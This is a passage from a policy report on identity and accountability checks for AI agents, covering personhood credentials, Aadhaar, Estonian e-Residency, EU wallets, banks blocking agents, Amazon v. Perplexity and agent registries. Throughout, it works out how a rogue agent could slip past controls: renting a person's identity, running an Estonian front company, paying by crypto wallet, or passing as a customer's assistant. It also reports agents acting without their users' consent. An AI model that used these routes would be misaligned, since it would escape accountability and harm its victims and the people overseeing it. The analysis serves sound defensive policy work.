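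Relying on documents excludes more people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep one. Biometrics reach almost everyone, although scanners may be less accurate for some groups than for others. Supporters add that 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions, so a credential that was easier to get could admit people whom services now turn away. That holds only if services accept it in place of existing checks.

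Critics also worry about the power of whoever issues the credentials. A hostile government could deny them to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create them for people who don't exist. Critics particularly object to Altman's position at both OpenAI and World, and Thubron quotes a former employee who accused him of creating the disease while wanting to create the cure. Several of the researchers behind the personhood credentials proposal worked at OpenAI, and they thank a member of Tools for Humanity for his contributions, though they say they don't endorse World ID.

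They answer the concern about power with audits, open-source software and a choice of issuers. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt that the choice of issuers would last, at least where a network distributes money or votes, because people have to join whichever network everyone else uses.

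## National digital identity: Aadhaar, e-Residency and EU wallets

Governments could issue personhood credentials, and many already issue digital identities that people can use online. Unlike personhood credentials, these identities usually name the holder, so a company that accepts one also learns who is supposed to be responsible for the account.

A good digital identity is much harder to forge than a photo of a passport. OnlyFake sold convincing pictures of IDs for $15, but a picture can't produce a cryptographic signature or match a fingerprint in a government database. These checks don't stop people from lending their identities to a rogue agent, because the lender is a real person who passes every one. Whether people do so therefore depends mostly on what they would earn and what they would risk.

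Three systems show how much the lender's part can vary.

| | Aadhaar (India) | e-Residency (Estonia) | EU wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Residents of India | Foreigners whom Estonia approves | Residents and businesses in the EU |
| What a login proves | The code, fingerprint or face matches one person's record | Someone has the card and knows its PINs | Someone can unlock the phone that holds the credential |
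| Who receives the proof | Organisations allowed to query the central system | Estonian services, and others that accept its signatures | Services registered to request data from wallets |
| What a lender would do | Forward a code, or appear for a scan | Hand over the card and PINs | Approve each request, or hand over the unlocked phone |

### Aadhaar

Aadhaar gives each resident of India a single 12-digit number. At enrolment, an operator records the person's fingerprints, irises and face, and the system compares them with the records of people who already have a number. More than a billion people have enrolled, which makes Aadhaar a far larger uniqueness check than World ID.

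To check a customer remotely, a company sends the central system the customer's Aadhaar number and a fingerprint, a face scan or a code texted to the customer's phone. The system reports whether they match and sometimes also supplies the customer's name, address and photo.

These methods differ greatly in how well they protect against a holder lending an identity. A holder can forward a code to an agent within seconds. A fingerprint or live face scan requires the holder to be present, but usually only when the account is opened. After that, someone else can use the SIM card or bank account, as happens with money mules.

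A unique ID number can still limit how much each person who lends their identity can supply. India's cap of nine SIM cards per person works only if phone companies can recognise a customer who has already bought nine, which is easier if each customer has a single ID number. But the ID number doesn't show who has the phones.

Stricter checks also exclude honest people. Manual work can wear down fingerprints until a scanner no longer recognises them. Ration shops have turned away people entitled to subsidised food because the scan or the network failed. These people can't switch providers, as a customer of an overcautious bank might.

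In 2018 India's Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare but stopped private companies from demanding it. Parliament later let banks and phone companies use it to verify customers who agree. Other customers can show a different document, so an agent with a forged document might avoid Aadhaar.

### How Estonia checks e-residents

Estonia has issued digital identities to foreigners since 2014. E-residents get a card they can use to log in to Estonian online services and sign documents, but it has no photo and gives no right to enter the country. In September 2026, the e-Residency programme's statistics page listed more than 144,000 e-residents and 44,000 companies founded by them. Many of the cards have expired, and just over 63,000 were valid early that year, according to e-Residency's *Estonian e-residents generated a record €125 million of state revenue in 2025*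 (2026).

Applicants have to explain why they want the card and pass a background check. They must then appear in person at an Estonian embassy or consulate, where staff verify their identity and take their fingerprints, so software can fill in the form but can't complete the process by itself. The Estonian Ministry of Finance's *The Estonian national risk assessment report in the field of money laundering* (2025) reports that the share of refusals rose from 2% in 2018 to 10.9% in 2024, which it attributes to better checks.

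The in-person step has had one known lapse. From 2021 a contractor also handed out cards in five cities. Police ended the arrangement after finding that someone without authorisation had issued documents in Bangkok and that the same breach had occurred at a second site, according to ERR News' *PPA's foreign partner breaches Estonian e-residency card issuing procedures*. The Ministry of Finance says police checked all 1,365 cards issued this way and found none that had gone to the wrong person.

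The background check is weaker than the identity check because Estonia often can't learn about an applicant's past if it has no police or judicial cooperation with the applicant's country. Since July 2025, under Estonia's Identity Documents Act, police have returned applications from citizens of listed high-risk countries without reviewing them, with some exceptions.

Even information that Estonia could obtain did not always reach the right people. The National Audit Office of Estonia found that police had issued cards to foreigners with criminal records abroad and had not revoked the cards of some e-residents who committed crimes in Estonia. This was partly because police had no software to search the criminal records database in bulk. Since June 2022 police have automatically checked e-residents against national and European databases, which may have closed part of this gap.

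Estonia wants to replace the card and the embassy visit with a phone app that scans the applicant's face and uses their passport. The Baltic Times' *E-residents of Estonia contributed twice the expected revenue to the state* reports that the remote check is planned for 2027, but the law has to change. The programme's managers expect at least 20% more new companies and €3–9 million in extra tax revenue each year.

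Biometric Update (2026) quotes the commentator Tambur's warning that the cumbersome card "baked in a high-confidence identity step". The concern is strongest if the app accepts a photo of the passport instead of reading its chip. Even if it reads the chip, the app would have to confirm that the live face was real.

### A company with an absent owner

An e-resident can set up a private limited company online and run it from another country. A rogue agent could use such a company as a front to sign contracts, rent servers and invoice clients, and anyone who looked the company up would find a real person on its board.

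The agent would need an e-resident to sign whatever it asked them to, or to hand over the card and its PINs. The Estonian Ministry of Finance's *Analysis of risks related to the e-Residency programme* (2022) lists two main forms of misuse: giving the card to another person and using it to commit offences.

Getting paid is the next obstacle, because e-Residency gives no right to a bank account. In a survey for the 2025 assessment, 43% of Estonian credit institutions said they applied stricter checks to e-residents than to other customers, while 57% said they treated them the same. But the 2022 analysis mentions e-residents who bought a ready-made company that already had a bank account, and so benefited from a check the bank had made on somebody else.

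The company also has to file annual reports. Of the companies linked to e-residents in spring 2023, Estonia had deleted 23% a year and a half later, mainly because they had not filed. Deletion would remove a front company that its owner had forgotten, but an agent could avoid it by writing the reports on time and having somebody sign them.

Each year Estonia's tax authority screens about 26,000 e-resident companies and other legal entities with an automatic risk model and checks around 370 of them (1.4%) more closely. These checks lead it to propose refusing or revoking about 170 e-Residency cards. The most common reason is misuse of a VAT number, so an agent that sold honest work and paid its taxes would give inspectors little reason to investigate.

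Human criminals have already used such fronts. In one case, they sold electronics across the EU without paying the VAT, at an estimated cost of €297 million. They moved some of the money through 11 Estonian shell companies, which involved 13 e-residents. The ministry rates the programme's remaining money-laundering risk as medium and says the harm mostly occurs abroad.

E-resident companies don't seem riskier than other foreign-linked ones. Between 2020 and 2024, 2.3% of companies linked to holders of valid e-residency cards appeared in reports to Estonia's financial intelligence unit, compared with 2.8% of all companies linked to foreigners and 1% of purely Estonian ones. These reports record suspicions, so the figures exclude any front company that never looked suspicious.

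Stricter checks on e-residents would not close this route, because a foreigner can also found an Estonian company through a notary. The founder can send an authorised representative, and the notary doesn't apply the same background checks as the e-Residency programme. The notary still identifies a real founder or representative, so an agent would again need a person.

A front company therefore looks feasible for an agent with a willing helper. Setting one up takes more work than renting a freelance account and leaves records with the business register and the tax authority. But the agent could then open several kinds of account in the company's name, and clients might trust a registered European company more than an unknown freelancer.

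### What an EU wallet proves

The EU's Regulation 2024/1183 requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, a free phone app that stores official documents. A user might store an identity card, driving licence and university degree, and show them to a bank or employer in another country. Companies will be able to have wallets too.

The wallet limits what each recipient learns about a user. With selective disclosure, a user can prove that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth, as Mediafax's *Portofelul digital al UE ajunge pe telefoanele europenilor* explains. The design also allows zero-knowledge proofs, and a dashboard shows the user who has received their data.

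Device binding ties the identity data to a cryptographic key that the wallet protects. A thief who copies the data can't use it without the key. A thief who takes the unlocked phone might be able to use both the data and the key, and so might an agent working with the phone's owner.

Under the regulation, a service must accept a pseudonym unless the law requires it to identify the customer. This protects privacy, but a service that sees only a pseudonym can't tell who is responsible if an agent is using the account. Pseudonyms also don't stop repeat sign-ups unless the wallet gives each person only one per service, like Ana's code at the freelance platform.

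Germany's first wallet won't support pseudonymous logins, according to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*. A study for the German consumer federation found that services could compare the signed credentials they receive and link a user's activity. The first version may therefore offer honest users less privacy than a personhood credential would, without making credentials any harder to lend.

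Critics of the German plans also object to a clause that would let a ministry, without a vote in parliament, approve new ways of verifying people. They fear the clause could bring back identification by video call. Anyone who got through a weak check at that point would hold a genuine, signed credential in somebody else's name.

### A duty to accept wallets

Banks, phone companies and some other private services will have to accept wallets by about December 2027 if the law or a contract obliges them to use strong authentication. Small companies are exempt. The largest online platforms must also accept wallets for logins. Users can choose whether to use a wallet.

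A duty to accept wallets can't make it harder for an agent to open an account, because it adds a way to sign up and leaves the old ones in place. A bank that accepts both a wallet and a photo of a passport is as exposed to forged passports as before. The wallet reduces that exposure only if the bank stops accepting the photo, and then the bank needs another way to check customers without a wallet.

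Hosting companies and freelance platforms may fall outside the duty. They could still choose to ask for a wallet, which would cost them less than running their own document checks. Mediafax reports that experts worry about "over-identification", where organisations start demanding official identity checks they never required before because the checks have become easy. That would leave rogue agents with fewer services they could use without proving an identity, but it would also take anonymous accounts away from everyone else.

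### Which countries have wallets

EU member states have until 24 December 2026 to offer a wallet, and most will miss the deadline. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted three that had done so. These were presumably Italy, France and Finland, which Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* described as furthest along.

| Country | Last reported position |
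|---|---|
| Italy, France, Finland | Furthest along in September, building on existing apps |
| Bulgaria | Also among the leaders, according to Mediafax |
| Croatia | Slightly behind, adapting an existing app |
| Greece, Slovakia | Private testing in September |
| Germany | Limited first version due on 2 January 2027 |
| Latvia | First half of 2027 |
| Sweden | 2028 at the earliest |

On 2 December a Latvian official went further, saying that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The two accounts may differ over what counts as a wallet. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements in December, so a country could have a working but uncertified app.

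The wallet apps also have to work with one another. At a test event in late 2025, 74% of tests between participants' systems succeeded, but only 44% of tests against the EU's reference software did, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. Results have probably improved since then, but a company with customers across Europe will need to keep its older identity checks for years, and a rogue agent could use those instead.

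### What a lender risks

The main penalty in Estonia for lending an e-resident's card is cancellation. Under the Identity Documents Act, police may revoke the card's certificates if somebody could use its key without the holder's consent, or if the holder has seriously breached the terms of use. Only the second ground applies to a holder who lends the card willingly. The Act's chapter on penalties lapsed in 2015, but a lender who knowingly helped with a fraud could still face ordinary criminal charges.

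Police invalidated 227 cards after follow-up checks in 2024, up from 29 in 2020. The 2024 figure is roughly 0.4% of the about 60,000 valid cards. The ministry doesn't say how many of these holders had lent their cards. From 2020 to 2024, police revoked 78 cards for suspected money laundering.

Criminal cases are much rarer. Estonian courts reached 31 final decisions involving money-laundering charges between 2020 and 2024, and only one concerned the company of an e-resident, who lived in Estonia. Most other e-residents live abroad, where the evidence and victims also tend to be, so Estonia generally leaves such cases to other countries.

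A simple calculation shows why the chance of getting caught matters so much. Suppose a lender earns $R$ a year, faces a yearly chance $p$ of getting caught, and would then lose a credential worth $V$ to them and pay a fine $F$. Lending pays if

$$R > p\,(V + F)$$

If $p$ is roughly one in 264 and the lender got the card only to rent it out, so that $V$ is close to zero, a fine of €10,000 (an invented figure) would deter only people who earned less than about €38 a year from the rental, which is within the range of what Idena's participants might have cost. The fine would have to exceed €317,000 to deter someone who earned €100 a month. If police caught one lender in ten each year, €12,000 would be enough.

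The true chance for a lender could be higher than 0.4%, because police look for suspicious behavior, or lower if the agent did honest work. Some lenders may also fear a criminal record more than any fine. The Americans who helped North Korean workers received 18 to 108 months in prison, but they had taken part in fraud, and it is unclear what share of such helpers get caught.

India's Aadhaar Act makes impersonation a crime, which applies more clearly to the person who uses a borrowed identity than to the person who lends it. The EU regulation largely leaves penalties for lenders to national law, and the wallets are too new to have an enforcement record.

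There seems to be no general shortage of people a rogue agent could ask for help. *Money laundering and terrorist financing*, from Estonia's Government Office, describes criminals who search worldwide for people and companies willing to join a scheme temporarily. A rogue agent would compete with these criminals for the same helpers, though it could offer work that looked less criminal.

Wallets may deter outright lending better than e-resident cards do, because $V$ is larger. A person who hands over an unlocked phone could expose their medical prescriptions, their bank account and every document in the wallet. But a lender can keep the phone and approve a single request when the agent opens an account, which takes a few seconds and risks much less. A service could make this harder by asking for the wallet again before each payout, so the agent would need the lender's cooperation each time.

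## Customers' AI agents inside bank and shop accounts

Many people already let AI agents use their accounts to do tasks for them. On 22 October 2026, the news site Axios reported that large American banks had found such agents operating inside customers' accounts. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that some of the agents appeared to take actions their users had not asked for. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue and got into the account by itself.

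The evidence for agents acting independently is thin. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told her the bank had not observed any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Two of Reuters' own sources confirmed that banks were blocking agents, but IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the claims that agents acted independently came only from Axios. Nobody has confirmed that a customer lost money, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.

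Mills later described most of the activity as fairly ordinary. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, she said the agents were largely following instructions from customers who had shared their logins against the banks' rules. As an example of an unapproved action, she described an agent that phoned a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder. David Sacks, whom CBS calls the White House AI czar, argued that such cases "are in no way cyberattacks" and that banks should support agents that customers have authorised.

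The reports are therefore not evidence that an ownerless agent has held a bank account. But the executive's admission matters here because, if a bank can't tell a customer's agent from a rogue one, a rogue agent in a stolen or rented account could pass for a customer's assistant.

### Blocking, read-only access and new terms

Several banks had announced restrictions before the Axios report. The table draws mainly on the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Its entries on the November changes at Citigroup, PNC and Citizens come from TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

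| Company | Rule for outside agents | What customers may still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No logging in with a customer's credentials | Share read-only data through approved providers |
| Citigroup | No logging in or transacting, and customers answer for any agent they let in | Share limited read-only data through approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks agents, including Meta's assistant Muse | Use Schwab's own assistant, with read-only connections in development |
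| Wells Fargo | No general block, but customers have borne the risk since 24 November | Use an agent, unless Wells Fargo restricts it |
| PNC and Citizens | Customers answer for the agents they let in | Not stated |

From 1 January 2027, Chase's terms will also treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* uses similar wording, and Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, cites a report that the change affects millions of customers. These terms cover agents that the banks fail to block. They settle who pays when an agent acts on someone's behalf, but if a rogue agent stole a customer's password, the customer never gave it access and might have to convince the bank that the agent was not theirs.

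Banks also have a financial motive to block agents, even ones that obey their users perfectly. An agent could move a customer's idle cash from a checking account that pays about 0.1% to an alternative that pays between 3.3% and 5%. The National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year.

### When automation stops being suspicious

Banks and websites have long treated automation as a sign of abuse, because few honest customers had software that could log in and act for them. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports a conference panel's view that banks built their fraud and identity defenses for humans, not for agents that use a customer's own credentials.

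Suppose a bank detects $a$ automated sessions that are abusive and $g$ that serve real customers. The chance that any one of them is abusive is

$$P = \frac{a}{a+g}$$

In an invented example, a bank sees 100 automated sessions, of which 99 are abusive and one is honest, so an automated session has a 99% chance of being abusive. If customers' agents add another 9,899 honest sessions, that chance falls to about 1%, even though the abusive agents have not changed. The bank would then need another way to identify the 99 abusive sessions.

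Other signals have also become harder to interpret. Faulkner (2026), in a commentary for the payments industry, notes that an agent's requests don't come from the customer's device. This used to suggest an intruder, but it is normal for an assistant that runs in its maker's data center. It would also be true of a rogue agent on a rented server. Faulkner warns that fraud models trained on human behavior can stop honest customers or approve activity they should block.

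A banking source was more reassuring, telling Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' credentials. Both descriptions could be true if banks can recognise well-known assistants but can't identify who is behind an unfamiliar one.

For now, a bank can refuse every agent without annoying many customers. Schwab blocks only about 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said in Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report* that few people seemed to use agents for their finances. That may not last, since Muse came out on 8 September and was the most popular free app in Apple's US store a week later. As more customers ask for agents, a blanket ban becomes harder to keep.

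### Amazon v. Perplexity

Online shops faced the same problem earlier. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), Amazon complained that the agent's requests resembled ordinary browsing, that it sent private account information to Perplexity's servers, and that Perplexity ignored several demands to stop.

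Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, so, like the banks, it has both commercial and security reasons to object to agents.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

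An older case seemed to favor Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke another company's access even if users willingly gave that company their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon sued. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon's site while the case continued, but the order never took effect because Perplexity appealed.

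On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. It read "access" as entering a computer system, which under the statute only a person can do, and it treated the agent as a tool. On that reading, the customer had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not, so it no longer mattered under this law whether Amazon had told Perplexity to stay away. McCarthy (2026), who had called the earlier decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents, welcomed the result in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

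Comet's technical set-up also mattered to the judges. Comet sent what was on the screen from the customer's device to Perplexity, which sent back instructions for the device to carry out. Perplexity's servers did not connect directly to Amazon's. Judges might rule differently on an agent that works in another way.

On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, and Amazon then filed an amended complaint. Amazon claims that Perplexity told the appeals court something contradicted by data from its own servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing in November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about activity by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Around the start of December, the judge dismissed parts of the new complaint but let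 the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet decided the whole case.

### Agents that do not declare themselves

The August ruling does not give agents a right to hide that they are agents when they use a shop. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* stresses that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon can also use technical means to block the agents it recognises.

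Amazon blocked Meta's AI agent, Muse, and customers who tried to shop through it got a message that this broke the conditions they had accepted. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* reports that Amazon objected because Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' credentials. Meta answers that it holds the credentials in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them.

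Muse may also have a weaker legal position than Comet. It runs on a virtual machine with its own browser, so its requests presumably reach Amazon from Meta's systems and not from the customer's phone. The Ninth Circuit relied partly on the fact that Comet's requests came from the customer's own device. Amazon has declined to comment on possible legal action.

A rogue agent would probably connect directly from a rented server too, but the bigger difference is that it has no user. If the law treats an agent as a tool, a court has to find the person who used it, and the August ruling doesn't address a tool that nobody is using. An agent can also tick the box to accept terms of service, but if it broke them, Amazon would have nobody to sue. A shop can only detect such an agent and close the account.

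### Signing an agent's requests

A shop or bank could stop guessing about honest agents if they identified themselves in a way that others couldn't copy. A program can put any name it likes in the text that accompanies its requests, so a bare label is worth little. Web Bot Auth, a scheme for identifying automated visitors, uses cryptographic signatures instead:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one on its own web domain.
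2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site and a time at which it expires.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

Someone who copies a signed request can't use its signature at another site, and the signature soon expires. A valid signature therefore shows that the sender could use the operator's private key.

A valid signature doesn't show that the agent is behaving well or following its user's instructions, or that the operator is honest. Anyone with a web domain can publish a key, so a rogue agent that got a domain could sign its own requests. A site therefore also needs a list of operators it trusts.

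As with the email providers, how hard it is for a rogue agent to get in depends on the laxest operator on the list. The agent could also take over an honest customer's assistant, whose requests would still carry a valid signature. If a bank notices a fraudulent transfer, it can use the signature to identify and contact the operator, which can trace the request to an account and close it. How much that achieves depends on how carefully the operator checked the account holder.

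Signing was far from universal among consumer agents in autumn 2026. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself. Meta is developing a protocol, Poppy, that would tell a company when a personal agent is acting for a customer. In October, Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reported that major lenders would keep agents from making transactions until industry-wide verification of agents existed.

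Operators also have a reason to delay signing their agents, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Amazon has moved against shopping agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, and The Blaze (2026) reports that the retailer Kohl's and United Airlines have also blocked outside agents. An operator that expects its agent to be refused either way gains nothing by identifying it. But Shopify, which runs online shops for other merchants, lets Muse complete purchases. If more companies allowed agents to do this but admitted only signed ones, honest operators would want to sign, and an unsigned agent would look suspicious again.

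### Permissions in place of passwords

A signature identifies the operator, but a bank also needs to know what the customer has allowed the agent to do. A shared password can't show this, because it lets the agent do everything the customer can. The National Law Review notes that the agent's actions also leave no separate record.

With delegated access, the customer logs in to the bank and approves a specific permission. The bank then issues a token limited to that permission, so the agent never needs the password. Banks already let budgeting apps read accounts this way, often through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks. Mother Jones reports that Muse uses Plaid to analyse spending, although some users still type their bank password into Plaid.

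| Arrangement | What the agent can do | How the customer can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Anything the customer can do | Change the password and end open sessions |
| Read-only token | See balances and transactions | Withdraw the permission |
| Separate account for the agent | Use the money in that account, up to a limit | Switch off the agent's access |

The broker Robinhood offers the separate account in the last row, with limits and a kill switch, though the customer bears the risk. If an agent may spend $50 a day and its user notices a problem after three days, the user loses at most $150, whereas with a shared password the user could lose the whole balance. Schwab plans a stricter connection that lets agents look up balances and do research but not move money.

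Payment protocols apply the same idea to purchases. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the customer signs a "mandate" stating what an agent may buy and within what limits. The agent presents the mandate with the order, so a merchant or card company can check the purchase against it. A rogue agent could not produce a mandate without taking over the customer's signing key or talking the customer into signing.

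Delegated access, like an EU wallet, doesn't keep a rogue agent out while the older way in still works. Banks would have to reject logins by software, which again requires detecting them.

American rules on delegated access are also unsettled. A 2024 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would have required banks to give third parties authorised by customers free access to account data. A federal court blocked enforcement, and the first deadline passed in April 2026 without effect. The Bureau has since drafted a revision. The open questions include who counts as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge fees. Fees would give banks more reason to build connections for third parties, but small developers might keep using customers' passwords to avoid them.

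### Services that ask for no human

Some services, by contrast, welcome agents as account holders. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had about 1.5 million agent accounts but only about 17,000 human operators, an average of about 88 accounts each. The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many independent parties were on the site. A check that users are human would be useless on such a network, since it exists for software. A uniqueness check could still apply to the operators. With a limit of ten agents each, the same 17,000 people could have had no more than 170,000 accounts.

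An operator with 88 agents might also fail to notice that one had stopped taking instructions. On a site where every account belongs to an agent, the other users would have no particular reason to notice either.

A payment protocol called x402 can remove the need for an account. When a program requests something from a server, the server replies with a price. The program pays from a cryptocurrency wallet and repeats the request with proof of payment. The seller needs no name, password or card number. This helps honest developers, because their software can buy a small service without signing up for a subscription.

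A rogue agent could benefit for the same reason. If an email provider and a hosting company both sold their services this way, the agent could avoid the circular requirements that held up Mythos 5. It would still have to get the first funds into its wallet, but an agent in Tenner's position, with $4.75 and no documents, could start buying immediately. The hosting company could switch off a server after complaints, but if it knew the customer only by a wallet, it might not recognise the agent when it returned with a different wallet.

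## Proposals to require a registered person or company behind every agent

Under a registered-principal requirement, an agent could hold an account only if an official record named a verified person or company responsible for it. A hosting company could not serve a customer it knew only by a crypto wallet, because it would have nobody to contact or sue if the customer's agent caused trouble.

Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI and law, has made the proposal closest to this. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares agents to companies, which must register an address where courts can serve legal papers. A strict version of the requirement would work like this:

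1. The principal registers the agent. The registry checks who the principal is and gives the agent an identifier.
2. The registry records the identifier, the principal's legal name and an address for court papers.
3. Before a bank, hosting company or freelance platform opens an account for the agent, it looks up the identifier. It must refuse the agent if the entry is missing or revoked, and it pays a penalty if it skips the check.
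4. If the agent breaks a contract or harms somebody, the victim uses the record to sue the principal.

Hadfield leaves liability to legislators. They could hold the user or the model's developer liable even without fault, or let people sue the agent itself, which would then need its own assets or insurance. The duty to check the registry also creates what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". If the registry revokes an agent's entry, every company that checks it has to stop dealing with the agent.

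### Labels, delegations and a duty to refuse

Most proposals so far do not include a duty to refuse, and some would only label agents. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID with information for anyone who interacts with that instance. They thought IDs were most warranted where AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an ID could link a group of sub-agents to the agent that created them, but warns that IDs can be stolen.

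A signed delegation adds evidence that a user authorised the agent. The scheme in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lets a company verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the human has permitted the action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic methods that stop an agent from passing on more authority than it has. For example, an agent allowed to spend $50 could not create a helper allowed to spend $500.

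| Measure | What it gives the company | How a rogue agent might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The agent's identifier, perhaps with its operator's name | Leave the label off or copy another agent's |
| Signed delegation | Evidence that a user authorised the agent, and within what limits | Go without, or rent or steal a user's signature |
| Duty to refuse | A legal reason to turn away agents with no registered principal | Pose as a human, rent a principal, or find a company that doesn't check |

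Labels and delegations let an honest agent distinguish itself, but they don't by themselves close any account to an agent that has neither.

### A registry without a new law

In August 2026, Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the registry that came out of it. An agent registers with an independent registry, which ties it to a principal and issues it a pseudonymous identifier that works like a license plate. A freelance platform that sees the identifier doesn't learn the principal's name, but somebody the agent has harmed can ask the registry to trace the agent to its principal.

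This fills a gap in personhood credentials, which don't let anyone trace a holder who has rented theirs out. However, somebody has to keep a record linking identifiers to names. The workshop proposed storing sensitive data with a neutral third party, which would release it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm.

The registry also keeps a profile of each agent, which can include its model, its provider, its principal and what it is allowed to do. A company can ignore the registry, confirm only that an agent's identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile. Because these checks are optional, the scheme needs no new law, but a rogue agent could use a company that doesn't check. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents could have to provide more information for risky steps, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. This would come closer to a duty to refuse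 agents that don't provide it.

Hadfield's February 2026 paper explains that a private registry may not be enough because it can govern dealings between its members, but a victim who never joined has no claim under its rules. A public registry could cover everyone, but a legislature would have to create it.

Any registry also has to decide what counts as one agent. Software can copy itself, split into versions or merge with other software. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. If a thousand copies could share one identifier, a single dishonest registration would cover them all, much as one GitHub account served several of AISI's agents. If each copy needed its own identifier, an honest developer might have to register thousands of agents a day.

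### "Know your agent" products

Companies already sell checks of this kind under the name "know your agent", modelled on banks' "know your customer" checks. One of these companies, VeryAI, binds an agent to its owner through a palm scan. A platform can then check in under two seconds whether a verified human owns the agent, according to Biometric Update's *VeryAI leverages palm biometrics to bind AI agents to users*. The owner has to approve payments and other sensitive actions with a new scan.

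VeryAI claims that this creates an "unbreakable chain of accountability" back to the human. Requiring a new scan for each payment would raise the price of renting an owner, as would frequent rechecks of a personhood credential. But someone who rented out their identity and was willing to scan could approve whatever the agent requested, so the chain would lead to a person who knew little about what the agent was doing.

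Another company, Proof, has launched x401, a protocol that lets website operators ask who authorised an agent's actions (Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*). It does nearly the opposite of x402, a payment protocol with a similar name.

Independent evidence on these products is scarce. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether agent identity schemes would be effective or practical at scale. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) reported that the infrastructure for verifying an agent's identity and limits still did not exist at scale.

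### Rules and standards at the end of 2026

NIST's work began with agents that already have owners. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on agents inside companies and government agencies. The project's first phase explicitly excluded external agents from untrusted sources, a category that would include rogue agents.

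In October NIST followed up with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which also covers consumers' agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises the tenets. Under them, an agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. A practice guide with worked examples is still to come, but it will be guidance and will not require any company to refuse an agent.

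Few governments have gone further. The table gives the last known position of each measure.

| Place | Measure | Position | Would companies have to refuse unregistered agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Registration of high-risk AI systems | In the AI Act, for providers of listed systems | No |
| China | National platform giving agents digital IDs | Planned in May 2026 | Unclear |
| Estonia | Optional code for one agent per person | Draft bill in autumn 2026 | No |
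| New York | Registration of large AI developers | Due by 1 January 2027 | No |
| US Senate | Access rules for consumers' registered agents | Discussion draft, June 2026 | No, but large platforms would have to admit registered ones |
| Singapore | Governance framework for agents | Voluntary, January 2026 | No |
| United Kingdom | Existing financial rules | In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority said it planned no AI-specific rules | No |

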